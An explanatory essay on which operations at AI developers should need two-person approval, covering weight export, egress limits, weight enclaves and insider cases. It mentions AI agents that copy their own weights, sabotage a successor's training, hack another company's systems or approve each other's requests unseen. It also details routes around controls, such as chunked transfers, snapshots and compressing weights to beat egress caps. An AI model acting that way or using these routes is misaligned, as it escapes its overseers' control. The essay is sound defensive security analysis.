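# Which operations at AI developers should require multi-party approval

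## What multi-party approval is and whom it guards against

Multi-party approval is a rule, enforced by a computer system, that an operation runs only after the person who asks for it (the requester) gets agreement from at least one other person authorised to give it (the approver). It is also called two-party control, dual authorization or the two-person rule. The practice is much older than AI. The most secure vaults open only when two people use two keys, and manufacturers, food producers and finance departments have long had a second person review certain steps. Anthropic cited these precedents in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) when it argued that developers of the most advanced AI models, including itself, need two-party control too.

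AI companies have a particular reason to want multi-party approval, because a single command can copy a finished model to an outside server or switch off a filter for every user at once. Requiring a second person's approval prevents anyone from doing such things alone. It also makes the requester wait and takes up someone else's attention, so no developer can sensibly require it for every operation. The operations for which a developer does require it make up its approval list, and deciding what belongs on that list is most of the difficulty.

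By definition, the system must enforce multi-party approval. A written policy telling engineers to check with a colleague first will not stop a thief, and it may not stop a tired engineer. A rule also offers little protection if a single administrator can switch it off, because that administrator can then act without approval.

### What the operations act on

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run or alter the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets theft of the weights apart from other harms because it takes the model entirely out of the developer's control, and the thief can then train the safety measures away. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A long training run leaves many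 checkpoints, some of which never get any safety training. Promotion moves a checkpoint from research into use by staff or customers.

Fine-tuning changes an existing model's behaviour by training it further on a smaller set of data. It needs far less computing power than the original training and can make the model less cautious as easily as more cautious.

Two other safeguards are outside the model's weights. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags or blocks dangerous content, so an engineer can weaken it without changing the main model. A system prompt is a set of plain-text instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and editing one sentence can change how the model treats every user.

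### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to copy a checkpoint from the training cluster to a second cluster, where another team will test it for dangerous knowledge. She files a request that names the exact checkpoint, the destination and her reason. So that an approver can check the reason, she gives the name of the test, the team that will run it and the date of the results instead of just writing "evaluation".

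The system then confirms who she is, preferably with a physical security key as well as a password, and checks that her role allows her to make the request. Next it notifies one or more eligible approvers. Who chooses the approvers matters a good deal, because a requester who may choose anyone in the company will tend to choose whoever answers fastest, and a dishonest requester will look for the colleague who reviews requests least carefully.

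The approver passes the same identity check, reads the request, and agrees, refuses or asks a question. The system rejects his answer if he and the requester are the same person. If he agrees, the permission covers only this checkpoint, this destination and the next two hours. When the copy starts, a well-made system compares the actual command with the request and stops if they differ. Otherwise, the requester could get approval for a small harmless file and send a large one. Finally, the system logs both names, the reason, the times and what ran, and keeps the log where neither person can edit it.

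The time limit on an approval is easy to neglect. Without it, a single approval gives the requester standing access, or permission they hold all the time, and the approver has agreed to an unknown number of future operations.

### Approving entry and approving an act

The version Anthropic described in a July 2023 post was broader and looser than this. Anthropic wanted a design in which "no person has persistent access to production-critical environments". An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business justification and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this pattern on all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It added that major technology companies already used the pattern widely against insiders and advanced attackers, and that young AI labs without large budgets could adopt it too. The company was still putting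 the controls in place, so the post is good evidence of what one developer thought necessary in 2023 but not of what any developer does now.

In that design, the colleague approves access. He sees why the requester wants it, but not what she does with it. When approval is required for a single operation, she may already have access, but she can't perform that operation until he has reviewed and approved it.

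Access approval lets an engineer with a believable story act alone for four hours. If she mistypes a path in the third hour, nobody is there to notice, and any AI agent she starts can do whatever she can do. Operation approval covers all of that, but only for operations that someone thought to list, and it interrupts people more often. The interruptions probably explain why Anthropic could propose access approval, rather than operation approval, for practically every system at once, since people can tolerate one approval for an afternoon's work but not one per command. The two also combine well, with a colleague's approval to enter and a second approval for a few operations inside. In the strict sense, multi-party approval means approval of an operation, though entering a protected environment can itself be one of the listed operations.

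### Four cases that the rule should stop

Delaney and colleagues sort the dangers of internal AI use by who acts, a human insider or a misbehaving model, and by the means, motive and opportunity each would need. Multi-party approval reduces only opportunity, since it doesn't make anyone less skilled or less willing to do harm. The list of dangers should also include honest mistakes and outsiders with stolen accounts, which their guide mostly leaves aside.

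A malicious employee already has access to the company's buildings and systems, and a plausible reason to use it. The best-documented example in AI is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced his indictment for moving trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. At the time of his arrest, prosecutors alleged that he had uploaded more than 500 files over about a year, and that he had first copied the material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs to avoid notice, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. An approval rule for exports would have caught this only if the system had classified those uploads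 as exports, which is far from certain.

Prosecutors in the Ding case also alleged that a fellow employee scanned Ding's badge at the building three times, so that he seemed to be at work. Somebody who will do that for a colleague might well click "approve" for him too. Multi-party approval depends on the second person being independent and actually reviewing the request, and both are less likely on friendly teams.

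Multi-party approval also guards against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account and, with it, the employee's permissions. In July 2026, by Hacktron AI's account as reported in The Indian Express, three researchers at the security firm used an Anthropic model to help them break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the company's main code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said that it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks and that the repository does not contain its model weights. An approval rule would not have kept the researchers from reading code, since reading code is everyday work. They would have needed another person's approval for any operation on the approval list, but they got into more than one account. If approving takes only a login, a thief with two accounts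 can be both requester and approver. Requiring a physical key at the approval step prevents this unless the thief also steals the key.

Multi-party approval can catch honest mistakes. An engineer might mean to delete a test system's logs but name the live system instead, or promote last week's checkpoint instead of today's. A second person has a fair chance of catching the error if the request shows what the operation will actually do. If the approver sees only the engineer's own description, such as "clean up test logs", he will probably miss the error because the description reflects what she intended. Delay matters less here than in other cases, because an engineer who has made an honest mistake would be glad to be interrupted.

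The fourth case is an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself, such as running commands, editing files and starting jobs. Employees increasingly share their own permissions with agents so that the agents can do their work. Delaney and colleagues note that models inside AI companies often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluations, security controls and model weights. They warn that a misbehaving model might, among other things, covertly copy its own weights or sabotage its successor's training. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly includes theft and sabotage by models among the insider threats that signatories should protect against. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An approval list is meant to guard against the same conduct when agents direct it at the developer's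 own systems.

### Why a person and that person's agent are one party

If an engineer's agent asks to fine-tune a model that customers are using, and the engineer clicks "approve", it would be a mistake to count them as two parties, even though a log would show two names.

An agent runs on its user's instructions and with her permissions, so its request is her request, and her approval is only a confirmation by the requester. If she is malicious, she can tell the agent to make the request and then approve it. A thief who has her account also has her agent. If she has misunderstood something, the agent has very likely worked from the same misunderstanding, because she briefed it. Her approval helps only when the agent is misbehaving, because if she reads the request carefully, she may notice that the agent is about to do something she never wanted. That check is worth having, but it doesn't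 guard against the other three cases.

The same problem arises on the approver's side. An agent that can operate an employee's browser may be able to approve requests that other people send her, and she might even set it up to do so to clear a long queue. One agent could then file a request and another grant it without any human seeing it, and if both run on the same model, they may share a blind spot or a bad goal. So the approver has to be a person, and the identity check at the approval step has to require something that software cannot supply by itself, most obviously a touch on a physical key.

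### The arrest at OpenAI in October 2026

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that on or about 28 September he plugged an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room he had no authority to use. OpenAI staff found the recorder two days later.

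OpenAI has confirmed that it found a recorder and dismissed the employee it holds responsible. The rest is allegation, and there is no verdict. Alfozan faces a single charge, which concerns recording people's speech, and has pleaded not guilty. A week before his release in November, prosecutors said they were not aware of any evidence of espionage or stolen trade secrets. At the release hearing, they reported 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and remarked that there was "no spy story" before the court, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that by early December prosecutors were asking the court to take him back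 into custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

Even if every allegation is true, approval rules would have prevented little of the conduct, because planting a recorder doesn't involve a command to any company system. Locks, cameras and room searches guard against that. The conference room had no camera when the recorder was planted, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

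Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used an internal productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of senior staff, and searched for documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*. A developer could require a second person to approve every such search, but staff would not tolerate it. The better remedy is a search tool that returns only what an engineer's job requires.

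One alleged act does fit an approval rule. Investigators reported that he had opened a folder named "Saudi Gov Docs", according to a summary of Fortune's reporting in UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. If opening that folder had required a colleague's consent, he would have had to explain why he wanted papers on dealings with a government. An approval rule might also have covered the trade-secret material, depending on what it is and how it reached his computer. OpenAI has said that it has no indications that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, and operations on these usually head an approval list. The case is therefore a reason to take insider threats seriously, but a weak argument for multi-party approval in particular.

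### The main alternatives

Least privilege means giving each person only the permissions their job requires. It removes people's ability to take an action, whereas approval supervises how they use that ability, and nobody has to wait for a colleague. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. Least privilege doesn't guard against people whose jobs require dangerous operations. Someone has to be able to move weights, and that person can be malicious, careless or hacked.

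An egress limit is a cap on how fast data can leave a protected computing environment. It suits model weights because they are large. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit applies without human judgement, so a friendly colleague cannot approve a faster transfer. It does not protect against changes to a system prompt, because the prompt is only a few pages of text and never needs to leave the environment.

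A delay holds an operation for a fixed time before it runs, while the system alerts other people who can cancel it. This works well for deletions because it gives an engineer time to notice her own mistake, and the owner of a stolen account time to notice a request she never made. Unlike an approval rule, a delay lets the operation go ahead if nobody pays attention.

In after-the-fact review, someone checks a logged operation after another person has carried it out. The requester doesn't have to wait, and the prospect of review deters some people. But review can come too late to prevent harm. Google learned of some of Ding's uploads in December 2023, by which time, according to prosecutors, he had already taken hundreds of files. For a setting that an engineer can restore within a minute, review the next morning may be enough, and requiring approval beforehand would make sense only if the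 benefit justified the added wait.

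## How to decide whether an operation needs a second person

Published security standards don't give developers a ready-made list of operations that need multi-party approval. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers such approval in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, revision 5, 2020). Control AC-3(2) requires an organisation to enforce multi-party approval, which it calls dual authorization, for certain privileged commands (commands that ordinary users cannot run) and other actions. NIST leaves each organisation to specify which ones.

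Replacing the blank with a description doesn't help much, because a developer still has to work out which operations fit the description. The earlier text of a companion publication, SP 800-172, called for dual authorization of "critical or sensitive" operations, according to the Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue that maps security standards onto one another. The framework's mapping of Revision 3 of SP 800-172 shows the same blank as AC-3(2).

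*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts the NIST catalogue to AI companies that face the most capable state attackers. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical track includes security engineers from AI labs. The draft leaves the blank in AC-3(2) for companies to fill in, but adds that they should emphasise operations involving "covered models" and the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one specially vetted custodian must take part when the operation concerns weights. Some weight operations therefore clearly belong on the list, but the draft does not specify which. A covered model is one above a capability threshold that the company itself sets, so the company decides both which models count and which operations need two people. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) also starts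 from the NIST catalogue and proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats.

### The operations that NIST does name

Four other controls in SP 800-53 are more specific. AU-9(5) covers moving or deleting audit information, such as logs that show who did what. CM-5(4) covers changes to system components and to system-level information such as operating procedures. CP-9(7) covers deleting or destroying backups, and MP-6(7) covers wiping storage media, for instance before a disk leaves the building. The organisation still chooses which logs, components, backups or media each control applies to.

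Most of these operations destroy something. Deleting logs removes the evidence of whatever else someone did, and deleting backups removes the means of repairing it. Wiping a disk is just as final, and NIST mentions that someone could also falsely claim to have wiped one, leaving readable data on a disk that everyone believes is empty. An engineer can usually reverse a configuration change, but the danger is how far its effects spread. NIST notes in a neighbouring control that changing one component may have far-reaching effects on an organisation's work, and that developers sometimes don't know which work depends on which system.

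For configuration changes, backups and media, NIST also expects both people to have the skill to judge whether the proposed action is correct or follows policy. It suggests rotating approval duties among staff to make collusion harder.

The catalogue gives its general reason for requiring several parties to consent under a design principle called predicate permission. The requirement means that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to cause an unrecoverable action with seriously damaging effects. These closely match the honest mistake, the stolen account and the malicious employee.

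None of NIST's four specific controls covers copying data out of a system, which is the operation AI developers have most reason to fear. A developer that only imitated NIST's examples would require two people for operations on its logs and backups but let a single engineer copy its model weights. The general principle does extend to copying, because it covers access to highly sensitive data as well as critical operations. But it is only a recommendation to consider requiring several parties' consent, and it includes no method for weighing that consent against the delay. A developer can't weigh the two without tests it can apply to one operation at a time.

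### How large the harm could be

The estimate should start from the worst outcome one run of the operation could credibly cause. The average outcome is not useful, because nearly every export of weights is legitimate and harmless.

The estimate of harm should also include harm to people outside the company. If a developer counts only its own losses, it will measure the harm from a stolen model by the sales it expects to lose, although the thief may use the model against people who were never the developer's customers. NIST's description of the harm that high-risk users can do includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. A company has less incentive to count these harms, so someone who isn't on the team that wants the faster process should make the estimate.

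### Whether anyone can undo it

A developer cannot get back a stolen copy of the weights, but an engineer can often restore a broken setting quickly. A NIST control requires an organisation to be able to restore components within a set time from protected copies that are known to work. If a developer has tested this ability for a system, most changes to that system do not need a second person.

Restoring a system does not always undo what happened in the meantime. Suppose an engineer disables a safety classifier on Friday evening and a colleague notices on Monday morning. The repair takes a minute, but for more than two days the model may have given users answers that the classifier would have blocked, and nobody can take those back. The time until someone notices therefore matters more than the time the repair takes, and it is usually much longer.

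### Whether one person can complete it

A developer can check whether one person could run an operation alone by listing the accounts that have permission to do so. Usual practice is a poor guide, because engineers may always consult a colleague before promoting a checkpoint even if forty of them could do it alone. The list should include administrators, the accounts that automated programs use, and any AI agent that shares an employee's permissions.

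Some operations already need several people. Leasing a new data centre, for example, requires signatures from finance and legal staff, so another approval step would prevent very little. But having several people take part isn't enough. If a researcher prepares a job, an engineer schedules it and an operator starts it, each may assume that one of the others has checked it. NIST accepts a chain of steps as a form of shared consent if each step enables the next and no individual can enable more than one, so a chain that one administrator can run from end to end doesn't qualify.

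### How often it occurs

A small group of approvers can properly read 200 requests a year, which is about four a week. If there were half a million a year, or 2,000 every working day, the company would need about twenty full-time approvers to spend five minutes on each. Otherwise, approvers would have to spend far less time on each request. Staff who have to ask for approval all day also look for ways to avoid it. A US defence guide reproduced by STIG Viewer (2013) describes dual authorization as typically reserved for specific functions and warns of delays while people wait for the second approval.

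In an emergency, waiting for a second person can do much more harm than taking up staff time. NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring dual authorization where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response, and it drops the requirement for audit information in such cases. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be stopping an agent that is attacking another company's servers, or taking a faulty model out of service. An engineer should be able to do either alone. For other urgent cases, NIST describes an audited override, which lets people in certain roles bypass a control under conditions set in advance and leaves a record for others to examine.

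### Whether the approver can judge the request

An approver can judge a request to delete one sentence from a system prompt. If he sees only that a colleague wants to fine-tune a model on a file of two million examples, he can't judge the request, and his approval will mostly reflect his opinion of the colleague. A better request form can sometimes fix this, for example by including a random sample of the data or the results of a standard safety test.

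An approver who can't judge the content of a request can still expose an outsider using the requester's account by asking her, in person or by phone, whether she made the request. This does almost nothing against a malicious requester, who will say yes. A developer should therefore decide separately for each kind of threat whether a second person is needed. For outsiders, it may well find that a quick confirmation by the requester on a separate device works just as well without involving a colleague.

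### Whether a cheaper control does the same work

The case for requiring approval should rest only on the harm that other controls would fail to prevent. For example, if a low limit on outbound data rates would already give the security team a week to stop a transfer, approval prevents only the transfers that team would miss. Similarly, if logs are kept on storage that nobody can overwrite, which NIST lists as a separate control, a second person adds little to their protection.

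The comparison should include the weaknesses of the less burdensome control. An egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and an administrator may be able to raise the limit. If so, it makes sense to require a second person's approval for raising it. That happens a few times a year, whereas ordinary transfers may happen thousands of times, so the developer gets most of the protection of approving every transfer with a small fraction of the delay.

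### Whether another route has the same effect

An operation can pass all of these tests and still be a poor choice for the list if an unlisted operation leads to the same result. Suppose a developer requires approval for its "export weights" command. An engineer who wants the weights might instead snapshot the disk that holds them, restore a backup to a machine outside the protected environment, or send the file in pieces too small to trigger the rule. She might also give her own account a role that the rule exempts.

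Thiergart and colleagues describe a related problem in the chips that run AI models. In what they call a composition attack, someone combines individually authorised operations into a sequence that takes data out, and they report that current implementations have no mechanism to prevent it. An approver who sees one harmless request at a time would also struggle to stop such a sequence.

The remedy is to define listed operations by their effect rather than by the name of a command. "Any action that puts a complete copy of the weights outside the protected environment" covers copies made through a snapshot, from a backup or in pieces. Engineers then have to find the actions that fit the description, and the most reliable way is to ask someone who knows the systems well to try to get the same result without approval. The developer can close some of the routes this person finds and add others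 to the list. Changes to the list, and to the roles that decide who may approve, always belong on it, because someone could use them to get around any other entry.

If too many ways around the rule remain, the developer should accept that it will not stop a determined insider. The rule may still catch mistakes, since engineers who make them are usually following the normal procedure.

### The tests as an inequality

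The tests can point in different directions, as when an operation is dangerous but also very frequent. A developer can then compare the two sides in money. A second person is worth requiring when

p × L × d > n × c + w

The left side is the expected loss that the rule prevents in a year, and the right side is the loss that the rule causes. On the left, p is the chance that someone makes a harmful attempt in a given year, on purpose or by mistake, d is the share of attempts that approval would stop and nothing else would, and L is the loss if an attempt succeeds. On the right, n is the number of requests a year, c is the loss from the waiting and attention that each request takes, and w is the expected yearly loss from workarounds.

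The size and permanence of the harm go into L, and the frequency of the operation goes into n. The other four tests affect d, which falls towards zero if the operation already needs several people, the approver can't judge it, a less burdensome control would stop the same attempts, or an equivalent route is open. If d is zero, the left side is zero however large L is, so the severity of a theft isn't enough on its own to justify requiring a second person.

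For an operation with several dangers, the developer should work out p × L × d for each kind and add the results. Mistakes are more common than thefts and usually do less damage, and approvers catch a different share of them. Separate estimates also keep the developer from combining the loss from the most capable attacker with the success rate against the least capable one. Thiergart and colleagues plan for attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 skilled people over years. An attacker on that scale may be able to compromise two employees, not just one, so d is probably lowest where L is highest.

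Two invented cases show how the inequality works. Both set w to zero, which favours the rule.

| | Weight export | Routine experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a harmful attempt (p) | 1% | 5% |
| Loss if it succeeds (L) | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Share stopped only by approval (d) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Expected loss prevented per year** | **$5 million** | **$10,000** |
| Requests per year (n) | 200 | 500,000 |
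| Cost per request (c) | $500 | $50 |
| **Cost of approvals per year** | **$100,000** | **$25 million** |

### Weight export

At $200 an hour, $500 covers two hours of the requester's waiting and half an hour of the approver's reading. Even with this generous allowance, the rule prevents fifty times as much loss as it costs.

The margin is so wide that the guesses would have to be far off to change the result. With the other figures fixed, the two sides are equal when p is $100,000 divided by $500 million, or 0.02%, which is one harmful attempt in 5,000 years. Anyone who opposes the rule because of its cost would have to believe that attempts are rarer than that, or dispute another number. If p stays at 1%, the rule would cost more than it saves only if the loss from a stolen model were below $20 million, or if approval stopped fewer than one in a hundred of the attempts that other controls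 miss.

The guesses could also all be wrong in the same direction. If p, L and d were each three times too high, the expected loss prevented would fall by a factor of 27, to about $185,000, which is still more than the rule costs. If each were four times too high, it would fall to about $78,000, which is less than the rule costs. Under the original guesses, workarounds would have to cost $4.9 million a year to cancel the benefit.

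### Routine experiments

For routine experiments, by contrast, the cost of requiring approval exceeds the expected benefit, and by a much larger factor, 2,500. No estimate of p would justify the rule, because the break-even value is 125 and a probability can't exceed 1. Even if a harmful attempt were certain every year and only approval could stop it, the rule would cost $25 million to prevent a loss of $1 million.

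The break-even cost per request, two cents, is more informative here. That would pay for an automatic check but not for a person's time. The check could confirm that an experiment uses only permitted data and stays within its share of the computing power. A developer could also confine experiments. Thiergart and colleagues allow experiments to run code that has not passed full human review if they run in restricted environments away from the systems that hold the weights.

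Applying the rule only to "risky" experiments works if the system can identify them in advance and there are few enough of them. At $50 per request, the rule breaks even at 200 requests a year, so the developer would have to catch every dangerous experiment while sending fewer than one in 2,500 for approval. It is usually better to identify the specific step that makes an experiment dangerous, such as moving weights or removing a safeguard, and require approval for that step wherever it occurs.

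### How far guesses about p and L can carry a decision

Before enforcing a rule, a developer can log every request the rule would have caught, while letting all of them through. A month of these logs gives a fair estimate of n, and a short trial with one team gives an estimate of c.

A developer can't measure p, the yearly chance of an attempt to steal its weights, in the same way. Suppose that ten developers had each worked for five years without a known attempt. At 95% confidence, that record would still be compatible with a yearly chance of almost 6% for each developer. Ruling out a chance above 0.02% would take about 15,000 developer-years without an attempt. Developers therefore can't conclude from past experience that weight theft is too rare to justify the rule, especially since some attempts may have gone unnoticed.

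Estimates of L are no more reliable. The draft SL5 standard assumes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion, the same figure as the loss in the invented case, but an attacker's budget is a poor guide to what others would lose. L also has no obvious upper limit. If the loss from a single bad experiment is put at $1 trillion, requiring approval for all 500,000 experiments is worth the cost at a yearly chance of little more than 0.01%. The same reasoning would put every operation on the list. The best protection against this is to require whoever proposes a large L to describe, step by step, how this particular operation would lead to the loss, and to estimate p for that sequence rather than for disasters in general.

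The inequality is therefore most useful when one side is many times larger than the other, as in both cases above. A factor of fifty leaves room for serious errors in the guesses, unlike a factor of two. Suppose the export rule also covered routine copies between the developer's own clusters, so that n rose from 200 to 8,000. If the broader rule prevented no more loss than the narrow one, approvals would cost $4 million a year against $5 million of loss prevented, and the answer would depend entirely on guesses that nobody can check. The developer would do better to limit the rule to exports again than to argue about whether p is 1% or 0.5%.

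## Copying and exporting model weights

Whether an operation on model weights requires multi-party approval should depend on who holds a usable copy of the weights afterward. People at AI developers use "access to weights" to mean anything from asking a model a question to putting its file on the public internet. A single approval rule for all these operations would interrupt thousands of harmless actions a day, and staff would soon get exceptions broad enough to allow a dangerous one.

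| Operation | Who holds a usable copy afterwards | Where approval should attach |
|---|---|---|
| A server loads weights to answer users | A machine that already has permission | Changes to the programs and machines that may load weights |
| A researcher runs a model through an interface | Nobody new | Nowhere |
| A person reads the raw file | Possibly that person | Entry to the environment, for a limited time |
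| A copy moves between clusters | The second cluster | The copy, if the second cluster has weaker protection |
| A copy goes to a cloud partner or outside evaluator | Another organisation | Each new pairing of model and recipient |
| Someone releases a decryption key | Whoever has the encrypted file | Each release to a person, and changes to automatic release |
| The developer publishes weights | Everyone | Each publication |

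### Running a model without receiving its file

Suppose a developer has 5,000 servers and each loads the weights once a week, after a restart or an update. That makes 260,000 loads a year, and software starts nearly all of them. An approver would see the same request every two minutes, day and night, and would have nothing to judge.

Loading the weights can still be part of a theft. An engineer who alters the program that reads the weights, or adds her own server to the list of permitted machines, can obtain the weights file in what looks like normal operation. A second person should therefore approve changes to that program and that list. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes similar controls on code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, where some changes need additional reviews and every change is cryptographically signed.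 Anthropic also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes. This saves reviewers time, but a person should still approve any change to a program that can read the weights.

Hardware can restrict a server without involving an approver. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers for running finished models, with strict partitions between systems and some connections that carry data in only one direction. These limits apply to every load, whatever the time of day.

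A researcher can't obtain the weights file through an interface that only lets her send text to the model and get text back. But she could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, which is why Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect. Limiting how much she can use the model works better than requiring approval, because an approver who looks at one question can't tell whether it belongs to an honest experiment or an imitation project. An interface that lets her run her own code on the same system as the weights needs different treatment, because she may then be able to read the file.

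### Reading the raw file

Some people need the weights file itself. An engineer may have to repair a damaged checkpoint or compress a model for cheaper chips, and a researcher may want to trace how particular parts of the model produce a behaviour.

Anthropic says that an employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This rule is part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company activated them because it could no longer rule out that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model needed the protections.

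This is narrower than the design Anthropic proposed in 2023, which covered almost every system involved in building its models. It still requires approval for access, not for each operation. How much that matters depends on how long the permission lasts and how much data the person who has it can send out in that time. Anthropic hasn't published either figure.

The ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and most employees, but it excludes "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request time-limited access to them. This exclusion applies to every employee who is eligible to use the approval procedure. Consistent with this scope, Anthropic says that two-party control makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. The rule probably deters some dishonest insiders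 too, but ASL-3 should not be cited as a developer's claim to have solved that problem. Anthropic's announcement of the protections listed better defences against sophisticated insiders as future work.

Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as future work, so the controls had gaps when it switched them on. It reserved the right to change the measures, or to turn them off if a model turned out not to need them. The account is therefore good evidence for May 2025 but weaker evidence for any later date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a June 2026 paper, models an unnamed lab with much the same arrangement, including multi-party access for especially sensitive assets, hardware keys, and egress limits on employees' devices. That lab's controls are also not designed to stop sophisticated insiders.

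Most staff who work with a model every day need only its answers, which an interface provides, so they would not need approval to use the weights. Suppose a developer has 400 researchers, 20 of whom work on the raw weights file. Approvers would face 92,000 requests a year if all 400 needed daily approval, but only 4,600, or about 20 each working day, if just those 20 did. At five minutes each, the daily requests would take less than two hours, shared among several people. That workload is tolerable, but approvers will not keep reading 20 near-identical requests a day carefully for long. A developer that can limit what leaves the environment can let each approval last a week, which cuts the total to about 900 a year.

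### What weight enclaves add

RAND, an American research institute, has shaped much of the thinking about how strong such protections should be. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote its main study of weight theft in 2024. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, published a summary called *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the summary, the study identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated how feasible each was for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to states. It also defined five security levels and proposed preliminary benchmarks for each.

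RAND made level 3 more practical in August 2026 by publishing 262 controls designed for developers to put in place step by step within six to twelve months. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND rates as highly feasible. Level 5, meant to withstand the most capable states, takes far longer because it depends on special buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft early so that developers could order the buildings and chips in time to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

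The draft's design centers on the weight enclave, an isolated network inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Any training, fine-tuning, answering of queries or study of a model's internal workings that needs direct access to the weights happens inside the enclave. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there. The draft bars interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and types the next one.

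The draft requires a custodian who has passed the strictest of five levels of vetting to take part in every weight operation. Anyone who enters the physical area unescorted needs the same clearance, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Developers can enforce the two-person rule for weight operations either with approval software or by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

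Banning interactive coding improves security more than adding another approver could. A colleague who approves a four-hour session can't know what commands the researcher will type, but a reviewer can read all of a finished program before it runs. The ban also slows research. If testing and signing took half an hour, a researcher who tried ten versions of an analysis in a day would spend five hours waiting. People whose experiments don't need the protected weights avoid this delay because they can run unreviewed code in confined environments outside the enclave. Researchers who study the internals of the most capable model can't avoid it, though their work may matter most for safety.

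For a developer that is not yet defending against state attackers, a time-limited interactive session with a strict egress limit is a reasonable compromise. It protects the weights better against theft than against tampering.

### What an egress limit leaves for approvers

How long an egress limit delays a thief depends on the cap. The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the rate in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which gives these results:

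| Cap on outbound data | Time to send one terabyte | Most that can leave in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1,800 gigabytes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 180 gigabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 18 gigabytes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1.8 gigabytes |

With a cap of 1 gigabit per second, an engineer approved for a four-hour session could send out a whole one-terabyte model with time to spare. At 10 megabits per second, she could send less than 2% of it per session and would need 56 sessions to finish.

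The developer can then require approval only for transfers that need to go faster than the cap allows. Someone with a legitimate reason requests an exemption that covers one file, one destination and one period, and a second person reviews it. In the earlier invented example, the developer made 8,000 copies a year, of which 200 were exports. If only the exports cross the capped boundary, approvers see at most 200 requests a year and can read each one carefully.

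To choose the cap, the developer has to know how long its security team takes to notice and stop a transfer. If that is two days, the cap for a one-terabyte file has to be below 46 megabits per second. But a thief can first shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. The cap then has to be below 12 megabits per second, so a cap of 10 is just low enough. A smaller model needs a lower cap, because a 100-gigabyte file would be out in 22 hours at 10 megabits per second.

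Ordinary work has to fit under the same limit. Each token (a word or part of one) takes very roughly four bytes of text, so 10 megabits per second carries about 300,000 tokens a second. That is plenty for a research department, but perhaps not for a data centre that serves millions of customers or produces video. The cap there has to be higher, which shortens the time needed to copy out the weights. Data about a model's internal workings also takes up a lot of space. If each token produces 10,000 two-byte numbers at every layer of the model, the connection can carry one layer's numbers for only about 60 tokens a second. Thiergart and colleagues therefore place such research inside the enclave and suggest sending out summaries of the results. They also state that the whole method assumes the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave.

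The cap needs to apply at the boundary around the weights. If a developer limits only employees' devices, a hundred devices with 10 megabits per second each can together send 1 gigabit per second, and a thief who controls a server may not need the devices at all. A thief could also copy the weights in three months using a tenth of the 10-megabit allowance, and the transfer could look like ordinary traffic. The security team therefore has to track the total amount of data sent to each destination as well as the speed.

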